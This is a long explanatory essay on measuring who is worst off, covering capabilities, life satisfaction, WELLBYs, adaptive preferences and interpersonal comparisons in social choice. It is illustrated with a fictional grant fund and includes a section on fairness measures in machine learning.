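- bodily integrity, which includes freedom of movement and freedom from violence
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, such as being able to form attachments
- practical reason, meaning the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, including political participation

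Nussbaum derives her list of ten capabilities from human dignity and holds that a government must bring everyone up to a threshold in all ten. Ratti and Graves observe that it isn't clear where the threshold is.

Even with clear thresholds, the fund could use Nussbaum's list to draw up a shortlist but would need another method to choose an applicant from it. Ben may fall below the threshold for bodily health, and Chloe, whose life satisfaction is 2 out of 10, may fall below it for emotions or affiliation. Nussbaum does not allow a surplus of one capability to make up for a lack of another, so she has no exchange rate for judging which of the two is worse off. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she explains that she deliberately avoids an overall assessment of the quality of life because it would require a comprehensive view of what is valuable.

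In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson limits which capabilities count in a different way. She complains that Dworkin's envy test feeds the suspicion that egalitarians are motivated by envy. Her own standard, as Lundgard describes it, counts the capabilities people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Ben has a claim if he can't enter the polling station or the job centre. Being bad at cards gives nobody a claim, because it doesn't lower anyone's standing as a citizen. Chloe's unhappiness would count only if it kept her from taking part in work, politics or ordinary social life. This standard will seem too narrow to anyone who thinks misery is bad even for people who vote and hold down jobs.

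### Measuring capabilities in practice

Nobody can observe a capability directly, because it includes things the person could do but doesn't. The usual substitute is to measure functionings that people have achieved. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for instance, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. This substitute is fairly reliable for things that almost nobody would choose to go without, such as adequate food for a child. It is much less reliable for things that people reasonably want in different amounts. Someone who rarely leaves the house, for example, may be unable to go out or may prefer to stay home.

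Questionnaires can ask about the freedom itself. The health economists Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published one called ICECAP-A in 2012. It covers five things: feeling settled and secure, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving and progressing, and having enjoyment. For each, people choose one of four statements about how much of it they are able to have. A formula based on a survey of the British public then converts their answers into a score from 0, for no capability, to 1, for full capability. Ben would probably score low on independence, but Chloe could have a lower overall score if she feels unable to enjoy anything or get close to anyone. The fund should therefore not assume that a capability measure will always favour the applicant with a physical illness. The answers are still self-reports, so people who have adapted to hardship may overstate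 what they are able to do.

A third method, from the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, counts the ways each person falls short. It sets a minimum cut-off for each dimension of life, and anyone below it is deprived in that dimension. A second cut-off sets how many deprivations make a person poor overall. Suppose the fund uses five dimensions with equal weight, and that Ben has spent his money on the flat and can't pay for taxis.

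| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 17,000 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Health score of at least 50 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gets about town | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Secure housing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Has someone to turn to | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Deprivations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If two deprivations make a person poor, Ben and Dev are poor, which is half of the group. On average, the poor are deprived in 40 percent of the dimensions. Alkire and Foster multiply these figures to get an overall measure of poverty, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If Ben then lost his flat, he would have three deprivations and the average would rise to 50 percent. Overall poverty would rise to 0.25, although the number of poor people would stay the same.

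Counting deprivations can combine income, housing and friendship without putting a price on any of them. The United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research centre use this method for their global poverty index, which has ten weighted indicators and counts people as poor if the indicators in which they are deprived make up at least a third of the total weight. But the cut-offs affect the result as strongly as the weights do in an index of primary goods. If the fund lowered the income minimum to 15,000, Dev would have one deprivation and only Ben would count as poor. If it required three deprivations, nobody would count as poor.

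Counting deprivations also hides how far people fall below each minimum. Ana's 9,000 and Dev's 16,000 each count as one deprivation, though some versions of Alkire and Foster's method include the size of the shortfall when the data are numerical. Depending on which dimensions are chosen, the same misfortune can also be counted twice. Ben's deprivations in health and in getting about both come from one illness.

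### Publicity, stigma and paternalism

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who defends resources as the measure, doubts that capabilities can be open to public view in the way Rawls wanted. Lundgard describes this as a conflict between publicity and "sensitivity", meaning attention to each person's circumstances. A sensitive measure requires a lot of information, some of it private, and comparisons between people in different circumstances become unclear. Anyone can verify that Dev earns less than Ben, but verifying that Ben has less freedom is harder.

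Capability theorists reply that a slightly unclear measure of the right thing is better than a precise measure of the wrong thing. They also argue that people can make the standard public by choosing it together democratically. That helps settle which capabilities to include, but Dev could take part in choosing the list and still have no way to check how an official scored Ben. A published counting table would let him check, but it would leave out some detail and reduce Ben's privacy.

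Pogge also objects in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002) that the approach is insulting, because it requires officials to rank people's natural endowments as better or worse overall, so that Ben must get help on the grounds that he is inferior. Those who measure resources can treat people as simply different, and can still complain that a town has built its buses and buildings for only some of its residents. A capability theorist can reply that Ben's lack of freedom comes from the buses as much as from his body. Cash payments for disability raise the same problem, since claimants usually have to prove that something is wrong with them, and Anderson has criticised such payments for suggesting that disabled people are pitiable. Pogge's objection is strongest where an institution must assess individuals one by one, as the fund must, and weaker for measures such as ramps, which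 help Ben without anybody assessing him.

Critics also often call the approach paternalistic, because an official list of capabilities seems to prescribe how people should live. The standard defence is that it protects options and leaves people free not to use them. London and Heidari apply this to someone who is free to take time off but works long hours out of love for the job. Respect for that person's plans counts against forcing them to rest. But the defence weakens when a system measures functionings as a stand-in for capabilities, because the system then can't distinguish this person from someone whose employer allows no holidays.

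The fund can reduce this problem by examining conversion factors. It can check whether Ben's street has a step-free bus stop, what a taxi costs, and whether his employer would let him work from home. It can then work out what he could do if he wanted to. This is slower than reading a payslip, and the fund must still make a judgement about options that nobody has seen him take.

### Resource measures in machine learning

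Lundgard argues that these disputes carry over to machine learning. The quantities that fairness metrics equalise, such as predictive accuracy, are as easy to compare as incomes, but they are only a means to something people want. Lundgard concludes that these metrics share the bias of resource measures against disabled people.

The main case is online recruitment. Suppose a job site's program picks candidates to take a timed online test, and its developers make sure that disadvantaged groups get a fair share of the tests. A blind candidate may use a screen reader, which is software that turns text into speech or braille. If the test doesn't work with that software, the candidate has a worse chance of a job than others who receive the same test, and sending more tests to blind candidates would not help.

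Lundgard's other case is a real experiment, in which Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) trained a program that suggests the next word as people type. They applied the maximin rule to accuracy, to improve suggestions for speakers of African-American English, whom such programs tend to serve worse. Lundgard asks whether those speakers would want this. Some might welcome it, while others might find it insulting for a phone to imitate a dialect that they use partly to express solidarity. The experiment could not settle the question, because its testers were anonymous online workers whom the researchers asked to respond as if they spoke one dialect or the other.

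These cases show how a measure could mislead, but Lundgard presents no data on how many blind candidates fail inaccessible tests or on what speakers of the dialect prefer. A defender of resources could say that a test someone can't take was never an opportunity, and that the developers counted the wrong resource. Lundgard accepts that Rawls's full theory, which puts liberties and fair opportunity before income, might handle the cases better than the parts that programmers have borrowed.

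As an alternative, Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure. Developers and the people affected choose the relevant capabilities together, pick indicators for each, convert these to a scale from 0 to 1, average them, and then redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level. In the recruitment case, one indicator might be whether candidates can finish the test without reporting difficulties. Converting the indicators to numbers is optional, because capability theorists such as Nussbaum deny that one number can capture different capabilities, but a system that has to rank people can't easily do so without a single number.

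### What an AI system does to a person's options

London and Heidari use the model of functionings to define when an AI system benefits someone. A smart speaker that plays music on command lets Ben do something new, but they would call this a weak benefit if it makes no difference to anything he cares about. A meaningful benefit either improves his access to basic capabilities (they use Nussbaum's list of ten) or helps him live by his own considered values. A program that finds step-free routes across town could do both.

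They also set two conditions that any permissible system must meet. If a person had at least one way of living that met every basic minimum, the system must leave them with one. And for each life that was best by the person's own values, the system must leave them a life at least as good by those values. A monitor that an adult child installs in an elderly parent's home may break the second condition if the parent values privacy more than safety.

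The model compares one person's options before and after a system affects them. It is not a way of ranking different people. London and Heidari let the basic minimum depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the level that others can. If the fund ranked applicants by how far they fell below their own minimum, a severely disabled applicant could count as better off than someone with exactly the same abilities and a higher minimum, which would defeat the purpose of Sen's argument.

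Ratti and Graves suggest that developers can ask much earlier which conversion factors people need in order to benefit from the system. They imagine a company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses a program to choose the patients. The developers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, but people without secure housing don't. They may also discard scanned paper records that are full of errors, which would exclude patients from the poorly served areas where such records may be common.

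Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit to catch these assumptions. Developers document how they built the system, and software flags the passages that relate to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then study those passages and discuss changes with the developers. Ratti and Graves illustrate the process with the invented meal company but report no trial of the audit, so it is not yet known how many bad assumptions it would catch.

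Studies with real users are still small. In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had 12 people try a scripted chatbot, a language model and a search engine for questions about sexual and reproductive health, and judged the tools by what users became able to do, using eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. The same features, such as the tone or format of an answer, expanded capabilities for some participants and restricted them for others. An average score for accuracy or ease of use would have hidden this difference, though 12 people are too few to show how common it is.

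*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether language models can work out what a person is able to do. The researchers wrote 400 requests for help from people whose options are limited in ways they don't mention. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She is in Afghanistan, which bars girls over twelve from secondary school. The researchers gave the requests to 15 models and had another language model score the replies from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower for suggesting something the person could do than for understanding the person's situation, by 24 percent on average. The gap was 5 percent for the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, and 28 to 37 percent for the four weakest. Even GPT-6.1-Sol averaged only 3.08 out of 5 for the safety of its advice.

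## Happiness, life satisfaction and satisfied preferences

Chloe comes last in the queue if the fund measures income, but she might come first if it measures subjective welfare, meaning how well her life goes from her own point of view.

### Three kinds of subjective welfare

Subjective welfare can mean felt happiness, life satisfaction or getting what one wants. Felt happiness is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Researchers measure it by asking people how they feel at random moments, or by having them divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt in each.

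Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole. Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) suggests that the *World Happiness Report* is misnamed, because it ranks countries by a question of this kind.

Whether people get what they want depends on the world as well as on their state of mind. Economists usually infer wants from choices, especially how much people will pay. Sunstein (2026), in *Miswanting*, says that willingness to pay is generally a reasonable measure of what goods are worth to people and that it respects their autonomy. But Chloe can pay more than Ana for almost anything, however badly Ana wants it, so the fund could not use payments to compare them. Satisfaction surveys don't solve this problem. Adler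 (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, argues that they are poor evidence of whether people's preferences are satisfied, partly because people also want things outside their own minds.

Three cases show how the measures can give different results for the same person. The philosopher Daniel Haybron describes gloomy philosophers who are satisfied with their lives because they find their work worthwhile, and people in small towns who live pleasantly but long for the city. L. W. Sumner, another philosopher, describes someone who is content only because they don't know that their partner is unfaithful.

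| | Felt happiness | Life satisfaction | Gets what they want most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy philosopher | low | high | yes |
| Small-town resident | high | low | no |
| Deceived partner | high | high | no |

The philosopher is worst off when measured by happiness, and the small-town resident when measured by life satisfaction. The deceived partner looks badly off only if the fund counts whether people get what they want and knows about the deception.

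A fund that counts satisfied desires must also decide which desires to count. Parfit imagines people with a free lifetime supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but makes them crave it strongly every morning. If every satisfied desire made a life better, the addicts would gain each day. Most people would rather not become addicted, so Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's life as a whole. Plant thinks measuring life satisfaction amounts to counting whether those desires are satisfied, since people judge their lives by comparing them with the lives they want.

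### The person concerned as the authority

The main argument for all these measures is that people are the authorities on their own lives. The researcher Jan-Emmanuel De Neve says in The Independent's *How to tell if you are living below the wellbeing poverty line* (2026) that wellbeing is "in the eye of the beholder". The modest form of this claim is that Chloe knows things about her life that no official does. The stronger form, which philosophers call subjectivism, is that her life goes well or badly because she judges that it does.

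Cases where experts would have missed something give the modest claim some support. Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, point out that American women report less happiness than they did in the 1970s, although the pay gap with men has narrowed. An official who tracked only women's pay would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline in happiness. Some researchers blame longer total hours of paid work and housework for the decline, but nobody is sure of the reason.

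Plant accepts that survey answers are useful evidence but rejects subjectivism, the view that a person's own verdict settles how well their life is going. He imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters is having studied philosophy, which they have done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England. Subjectivism implies that their wellbeing has gone from the maximum to the minimum overnight, though only their opinion has changed. It also leaves out anyone who can't judge a life as a whole, so it implies that nothing could make a baby better or worse off.

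Felt happiness avoids both problems, because a baby can feel pain and nobody can become happy just by deciding to. But a fund that measured happiness could no longer claim to follow people's own judgments of their lives. It would put the gloomy philosopher first, despite the philosopher's objection that the work is worth the gloom.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, defines welfare as the satisfaction of a person's self-interested preferences, weighted by their importance to that person. He counts only the preferences the person would have after thinking calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. He makes an exception for tastes that won't change. For example, a bottle of cheap wine is a better birthday present than a volume of Shelley for someone who will never enjoy poetry, even if full reflection would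 favour the Shelley.

Arneson doesn't think everyone should end up with equal welfare. If two people start with the same resources and tastes and both gamble, the loser has no complaint. Nor does someone who gives up personal advantage to save the whales. He would equalise people's opportunities instead, and he defines these with a decision tree:

1. Each person entering adulthood faces a set of choices, and each choice leads to further choices. Every complete path through the tree is a possible life.
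2. Each path has an expected level of welfare, which allows for luck along the way.
3. Two people's options are equivalent if their best paths have the same expected welfare, their second-best paths do too, and so on down the list.
4. If people differ in their ability to find or follow a good path, and aren't responsible for the difference, their options must make up for it exactly.

Suppose Ben was already ill at eighteen, and his best path had an expected welfare of 60 while Chloe's had 90. Ben then had the worse opportunity, even if Chloe is more miserable today. If her misery results from choices she could reasonably have avoided, Arneson's principle gives her no claim. But if she has had depression since her teens, it may have kept her from following the path worth 90, and her real opportunity may have been worse than Ben's.

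No fund could draw the decision trees Arneson describes. He admits that real agencies would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts they needed, and that people would not trust governments to collect them. He allows that income or primary goods might serve as rough proxies for welfare, but thinks officials should drop any proxy that turns out to track it badly.

He agrees with Sen that what people can do with their goods matters more than the goods, but he doubts that anyone can say which capabilities matter without asking what people want. He writes that being able to trek to the South Pole is worth nothing to him because he will never want to go. He concedes in a footnote that his own theory has a related weakness, because it needs an account of how healthy preferences form, and that account can't itself rest on preferences.

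### The adaptation argument

Adaptation is the shift of people's feelings, aspirations or preferences to fit their circumstances. Sen, Nussbaum and the social theorist Jon Elster all use it to argue against subjective welfare as a standard. Applied to a fund, the argument runs:

1. What people hope for, and what they mind going without, depends partly on what they think possible.
2. So some people who have long gone without important things are as satisfied as people who have them.
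3. A fund that measures satisfaction will rank both groups as equally well off.
4. The deprived group is in fact worse off.
5. So satisfaction is the wrong measure of who is worst off.

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster illustrates the first premise with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He concludes that if people's wants adapted without limit, the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance, since any policy would succeed. He also concludes that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes.

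Sen supports the second premise with a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6 percent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 percent of widows did. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, calls this a striking contrast with the widows' real situation. She bases this judgment on how deprived Indian widows generally are in health and nutrition, and cites no medical examination of the women in the survey.

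Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't think of themselves as malnourished or feel angry about their conditions. Afterwards they washed more often, protected their food from flies and demanded clean water and electricity. They were also much more discontented, so the programme might have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

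The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Elster distrusts adapted wants because they form without people's knowledge or control. Nussbaum replies that this objection is too broad. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who give up such hopes are better for it. She thinks the women's case differs from hers because people have a right to clean water and adequate food but not to opera stardom. But then the argument depends on a list of goods that matter whatever people want, and a committed subjectivist won't accept such a list.

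### How far ratings recover

Ben rates his life at 7, the same as Ana, although his health score is 35 and hers is 90. Suppose he rated it at 8 before his illness and at 4 just after it began. The table shows how he would rank against Ana (7), Dev (5) and Chloe (2) if his rating recovered by different amounts.

| Share of the drop recovered | Ben's rating | His place among the four |
|---|---|---|
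| None | 4.0 | second from the bottom |
| 30 percent | 5.2 | third from the bottom |
| 50 percent | 6.0 | third from the bottom |
| 75 percent | 7.0 | level with Ana at the top |
| All | 8.0 | top |

If ratings always recovered fully after people fell ill, a fund that used them would eventually give a permanent illness no weight. If ratings recover only partly, the illness still counts, but less as time passes, so the fund would give priority to someone who fell ill last month over someone who has had the same illness for twenty years.

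In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 29 paralysed accident victims rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 for the comparison group. People often cite the study as proof that people adapt to anything, but the victims' average, though above the midpoint, was well below the comparison group's, and the researchers had no ratings from before the accidents.

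Later studies followed the same people for years. Oswald and Powdthavee, in *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), estimated that British people who became disabled recovered about 30 to 50 percent of the drop in life satisfaction, with less recovery after severe disability. Lucas (2007) used German and British data and found large drops in life satisfaction and little recovery. On either estimate, someone like Ben, whose life satisfaction has fully recovered to 7, is unusual, and a measure of life satisfaction would still capture much of what most people lose when they become disabled.

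Recovery from unemployment also seems incomplete. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for fifteen years and found that people who lost their jobs moved back towards their earlier ratings but on average did not reach them, even after finding new work. People seem to adapt even less to poverty. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi studied nearly 54,000 people in Germany and found little sign that ratings recovered while people stayed poor.

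Very poor people tend to report low satisfaction, contrary to the idea that they are content. The research organisation IDinsight surveyed poor villagers in Kenya and found an average satisfaction rating of around 2 out of 10, compared with about 4.5 for the country as a whole. Burger and colleagues note that homeless people usually report lower wellbeing than others, though not in every culture or every part of life. *The validity of subjective assessments of deprivation* (2025) compares deprived and better-off city dwellers in three emerging economies and concludes that poor people's own assessments are valid.

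These findings weaken the second premise as a claim about most poor or disabled people, but they are weaker evidence against Sen's and Nussbaum's central cases. The German and British studies measure a fall from an earlier rating, and someone who has gone without schooling or clean water since birth has no such earlier rating. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns cites research on people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in education chose to do so. She also quotes a review of development research that found only "limited support" for the adaptation argument. A fund could therefore expect to find many of the worst-off by looking for low ratings, but it would still miss some people who have never known anything better.

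### When adaptation improves a life

Even where ratings recover, people's lives may really have improved. Ben may have learned to plan his trips, taken up work he can do from home and found that he likes it. His days would then be better than in the first year of his illness, and a fund that still treated him as miserable would be wrong. Burger and colleagues add that it is paternalistic to insist that homeless people should be unhappy, and mention religious ascetics who live on alms.

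The philosopher Serene Khader offers a test for separating the two kinds of adaptation. As Robeyns reports it, an adaptive preference is worrying if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably not have formed in good ones. Ben's liking for his new job isn't worrying by this test, but a belief that he has no right to ask for a ramp at the polling station probably is.

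Khader also warns that outsiders can easily misapply such a test. A woman who eats last may have accepted her lower status, or she may be reluctantly giving up food to keep the peace in a house she can't leave. An official who sees only the first possibility will try to change her mind when she needs money or somewhere else to live.

If Ben's improvement is real, a fund that considers only how people feel should move him down its list. Many people find that unfair, because he would lose his place by coping well. Defenders of felt happiness can reply that somebody else is suffering more and the fund has only one grant. Sen's example of the contented disabled man raises the same dispute. Survey data can't settle it, because both sides can agree on exactly how Ben feels.

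### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

Many analysts who use life satisfaction measure wellbeing in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. To value a programme, they estimate how much higher or lower each person's rating is each year than it would have been without the programme, then add up the differences, sometimes giving later years less weight. In its 2021 guidance on judging public spending, the British Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at about 13,000 pounds.

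A plain total of WELLBY gains gives no priority to the worst-off. Suppose the grant could pay either for therapy that would raise Chloe's rating from 2 to 4 for two years, or for a mobility scooter that would raise Ben's from 7 to 7.5 for ten years. Chloe would gain 4 WELLBYs and Ben 5, so the total favours Ben, although he is already better off. A prioritarian fund could transform the ratings before calculating the gains. If it took their square roots, Chloe's gain would be 1.17 and Ben's 0.93, so the fund would favour Chloe.

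Measuring wellbeing by life satisfaction tends to give people with mental illness higher priority, whether a fund looks at how satisfied people are now or at how much their satisfaction would rise. *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), by Clark, Flèche and colleagues, found that in the United States, Australia and Britain, diagnosed mental illness did more to explain who was least satisfied than low income, unemployment or physical illness did. Part of this link may arise because depression makes people rate their lives more negatively, though a defender of life satisfaction can reply that depression also makes their lives worse.

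The charity StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for women with depression in Africa, has become the main test case. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that Plant founded, estimated in 2024 that StrongMinds produces about 40 WELLBYs per 1,000 dollars, possibly more than a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a workshop briefing, lists the objections of GiveWell, which also evaluates charities. GiveWell questioned the conversion from depression scores to life satisfaction, the assumed length of the benefit, and whether participants gave the answers they thought researchers wanted. Therapy may also change the standards by which people rate their lives, so that a higher number partly reflects a new way of answering. (The addition further assumes that a point means the same for everyone, which depends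 on how people use rating scales.)

Bednets mainly save children's lives, so their value in WELLBYs depends on the neutral point, the rating that counts as no better than being dead. If a child would live another fifty years at 4 out of 10, saving that child is worth 200 WELLBYs when the neutral point is 0, and 100 when it is 2. The neutral point doesn't affect the value of Chloe's therapy, because she is alive either way, but it could decide whether a donor gives priority to depressed women or to children at risk of malaria.

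### A headline number and rising aspirations

Burger and colleagues want governments to make life satisfaction the headline indicator of human progress. Many governments now publish dashboards with dozens of figures on areas such as income, health and schooling. Politicians can pick whichever figure suits them, and the dashboards don't show whether better schools make up for worse air. Burger and colleagues would use statistical models to estimate how much each condition contributes to life satisfaction, so that people's own ratings, rather than experts' choices, would determine how much weight each condition gets.

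They accept that the number can't rise above 10, that it may take years to respond to a policy, and that an average can improve while some people are left in misery or a country ruins its environment. So they would keep the other figures alongside it. They give two replies to the worry about adaptation. The first is that adaptation can't be complete, since national ratings rise and fall over long periods. The second is that progress is about change, so researchers can set aside stable differences between people. The second reply suits a government comparing this decade with the last, but it doesn't help a fund that must compare Ben with Chloe today.

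Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, objects that institutions also shape the standards by which people judge their lives. In his mathematical model, people can invest in broadening their outlook and refining their goals, which is good in itself but raises those standards. A simple version treats satisfaction as what a person has achieved minus what they hoped for. If a good school raises a girl's achievements from 5 to 7 and her hopes from 5 to 8, her satisfaction falls from 0 to −1, although she has achieved more and has a wider view of what she could do.

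Berggren derives the possibility of this result from his assumptions and doesn't estimate how often it happens. His result also depends on giving personal development some value of its own. Someone who thinks only feelings matter could conclude that the school made the girl worse off. Still, the women in Andhra Pradesh fit the pattern, since their lives improved and their discontent grew.

Chloe might also be what economists call a "frustrated achiever", someone who does well but remains dissatisfied because they expected more. A fund that ranks applicants by life satisfaction alone would put such people ahead of poorer people who expected little. Berggren recommends that evaluators also track how people's expectations are changing, along with signs of meaning and personal growth. The fund could ask Chloe what sort of life she had hoped for and how she feels from day to day. High hopes may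 explain much of her life satisfaction score of 2 if most of her days are pleasant, but if most are wretched, she also has a strong claim by felt happiness.

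## Comparing one person's wellbeing with another's

Chloe rates her life at 2 and Dev rates his at 5. A fund that puts Chloe first for this reason assumes that her 2 describes a worse life than his 5. Comparing incomes doesn't require this kind of assumption, but using any measure that depends on what people feel or want does. So does comparing some capabilities, such as dignity or security, which have no obvious objective scale.

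### Why preferences don't say who is worse off

Economists once used "utility" to mean something like satisfaction, which comes in amounts. Since the 1930s they have mostly used it for an order of preference, according to *Welfare economics*, an article on utilitarianism.net. In this sense, saying that one option has more utility for Ana than another means only that she prefers it. Dev would give up 10,000 a year for perfect health, and Ana would give up 1,000. Without some further principle, we can't tell from these preferences which of them is worse off now.

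The economist William Stanley Jevons raised the problem in 1871. In a passage that Narens and Luce (1983) quote, he wrote that each person can weigh only their own motives, because "between A and B there is a gulf". In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons between people were purely normative and had no scientific content. He still thought they had an important role in economics, as Pivato (2010) points out in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. On Robbins's view, then, the fund may compare Chloe with Dev, but it makes a value judgement when it does.

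Arrow showed in 1951 how little anyone can do without such comparisons. He asked whether any rule could combine people's separate orders of preference into one ranking for society. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, lists the four conditions Arrow set:

- The rule produces a ranking whatever orders of preference people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
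- The ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all four. Majority voting fails the first. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on whether the town should build a clinic, put ramps on its buses or open a counselling service. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers ramps, then counselling, then the clinic, and Chloe prefers counselling, then the clinic, then ramps. Two of the three prefer the clinic to ramps, two prefer ramps to counselling, and two prefer counselling to the clinic, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

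Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale. The only way to say that Ben's gain from ramps is large is then to compare it with another of Ben's gains. That brings in a third option, which Arrow's third condition excludes. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, concludes that without comparisons between people, the only possible rankings of income distributions are dictatorial, so there can be no ethical measure of income inequality.

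Sen argued that Arrow's rules are based on too little information. If the fund can judge that Chloe is worse off than Dev, maximin meets all four conditions.

### What each priority rule needs

Some features of a scale are arbitrary. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, but it could have been set at another temperature. An invariance condition lists the changes to a set of numbers that must not affect the ranking of options, because they change only how the numbers describe people. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) and work by Roberts set out most of the conditions below. In the table, u is a number for someone's wellbeing, a is any constant and b is any positive constant. A small i marks a constant or function that can differ from person to person.

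| What the numbers can compare | Changes that must not matter | Rules that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | any increasing function fᵢ(u) | only dictatorship |
| Each person's own gains, but nothing between people | aᵢ + bᵢu | only dictatorship |
| Levels | any increasing function f(u), the same for everyone | maximin, leximin |
| Differences | aᵢ + bu | plain sum |
| Levels and differences | a + bu | maximin, leximin, plain sum |
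| Levels and differences, with a fixed zero | bu | also the sum of square roots |
| Levels and differences, with a fixed unit | a + u | also the sum of −e⁻ᵘ |
| Levels and differences, with a fixed zero and unit | none | any prioritarian sum |

Suppose option A gives two people wellbeing of (4, 4), and option B gives them (1, 8.5). Maximin ranks A higher because A's lowest number is 4 and B's is 1. The plain sum ranks B higher, by 9.5 to 8. If only levels are comparable, replacing every number with its square root loses no real information. Maximin still ranks A higher, but now the plain sum does too, by 4 to 3.92, so its earlier ranking depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. If only differences are comparable, each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can add 5 to the first person's numbers, which gives (9, 4) and (6, 8.5). The sum still ranks B higher, but now maximin does too.

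D'Aspremont and Gevers also prove that certain conditions single out leximin. Three of them are widely accepted:

- The ranking of two options depends only on people's wellbeing in those two.
- An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- It makes no difference which person has which level of wellbeing.

The fourth is a strict form of Hammond's equity condition. Suppose two people prefer different options, everyone else is as well off under one option as under the other, and one of the two people is worse off than the other under both. The option that is better for the worse-off person must then rank higher. For example, (3, 50) must rank above (2, 90), although the better-off person loses 40 so that the worse-off person can gain 1. Leximin is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

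A fund that can compare only levels has few alternatives to the equity condition, even though the condition looks extreme. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the first three conditions hold, and people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, then either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. The fund cannot weigh one person's loss against the other's gain, because it cannot tell that a loss of 40 is large and a gain of 1 is small.

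Comparing both levels and differences still leaves out a good deal. In Roberts's example, a rule treats (10, 10) as exactly as good as (8, 14), so the first person's loss of 2 balances the second person's gain of 4. If the zero and the unit are both arbitrary, the rule must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10). It therefore can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also can't respond differently when everyone is destitute and when everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to all the numbers must not change its rankings.

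### How a change of scale reverses a prioritarian ranking

A prioritarian sum is supposed to reflect how badly off people are in absolute terms, so it needs more than comparisons of levels and differences. The next table applies two prioritarian formulas to options A and B, first with the original numbers and then after a change of scale. Each formula ranks the option with the higher total as better.

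| Formula | Numbers used | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | original | 4.00 | 3.92 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 10 added to each | 7.48 | 7.62 | B |
| Sum of square roots | each divided by 10 | 1.26 | 1.24 | A |
| Sum of −e⁻ᵘ | original | −0.037 | −0.368 | A |
| Sum of −e⁻ᵘ | 10 added to each | −0.0000017 | −0.0000167 | A |
| Sum of −e⁻ᵘ | each divided by 10 | −1.341 | −1.332 | B |

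Adding 10 reverses the square-root ranking because the curve flattens as the numbers rise, so the formula gives the worse-off person less extra priority. Even adding 1 reverses it, giving 4.47 for A and 4.50 for B. Numbering a survey's steps from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10 could therefore change which option the fund chose. Moving the zero doesn't affect the exponential formula's ranking, but rewriting a scale of 0 to 10 as 0 to 1 does, even though that change doesn't affect the square-root ranking.

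Developers often rescale data before putting it into a program. Rescaling everyone's numbers in the same way would do no harm to maximin or a plain sum, but it could change how much priority a prioritarian formula gave the worst-off without the developers noticing.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, notes that if wellbeing can be negative, even a scale with a fixed zero rules out some reasonable-looking ways of giving priority to the worse-off. But Nebel denies that prioritarians must accept the invariance conditions. If every number in a table doubles, either everyone's life has become twice as good or the unit has become smaller. The conditions treat both cases alike, and Nebel thinks a rule may reasonably treat them differently. On this view, a prioritarian can define priority in terms of wellbeing itself and treat the numbers as labels. That answers the objection in principle,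 but a fund that uses square roots still has to specify what kind of life counts as zero.

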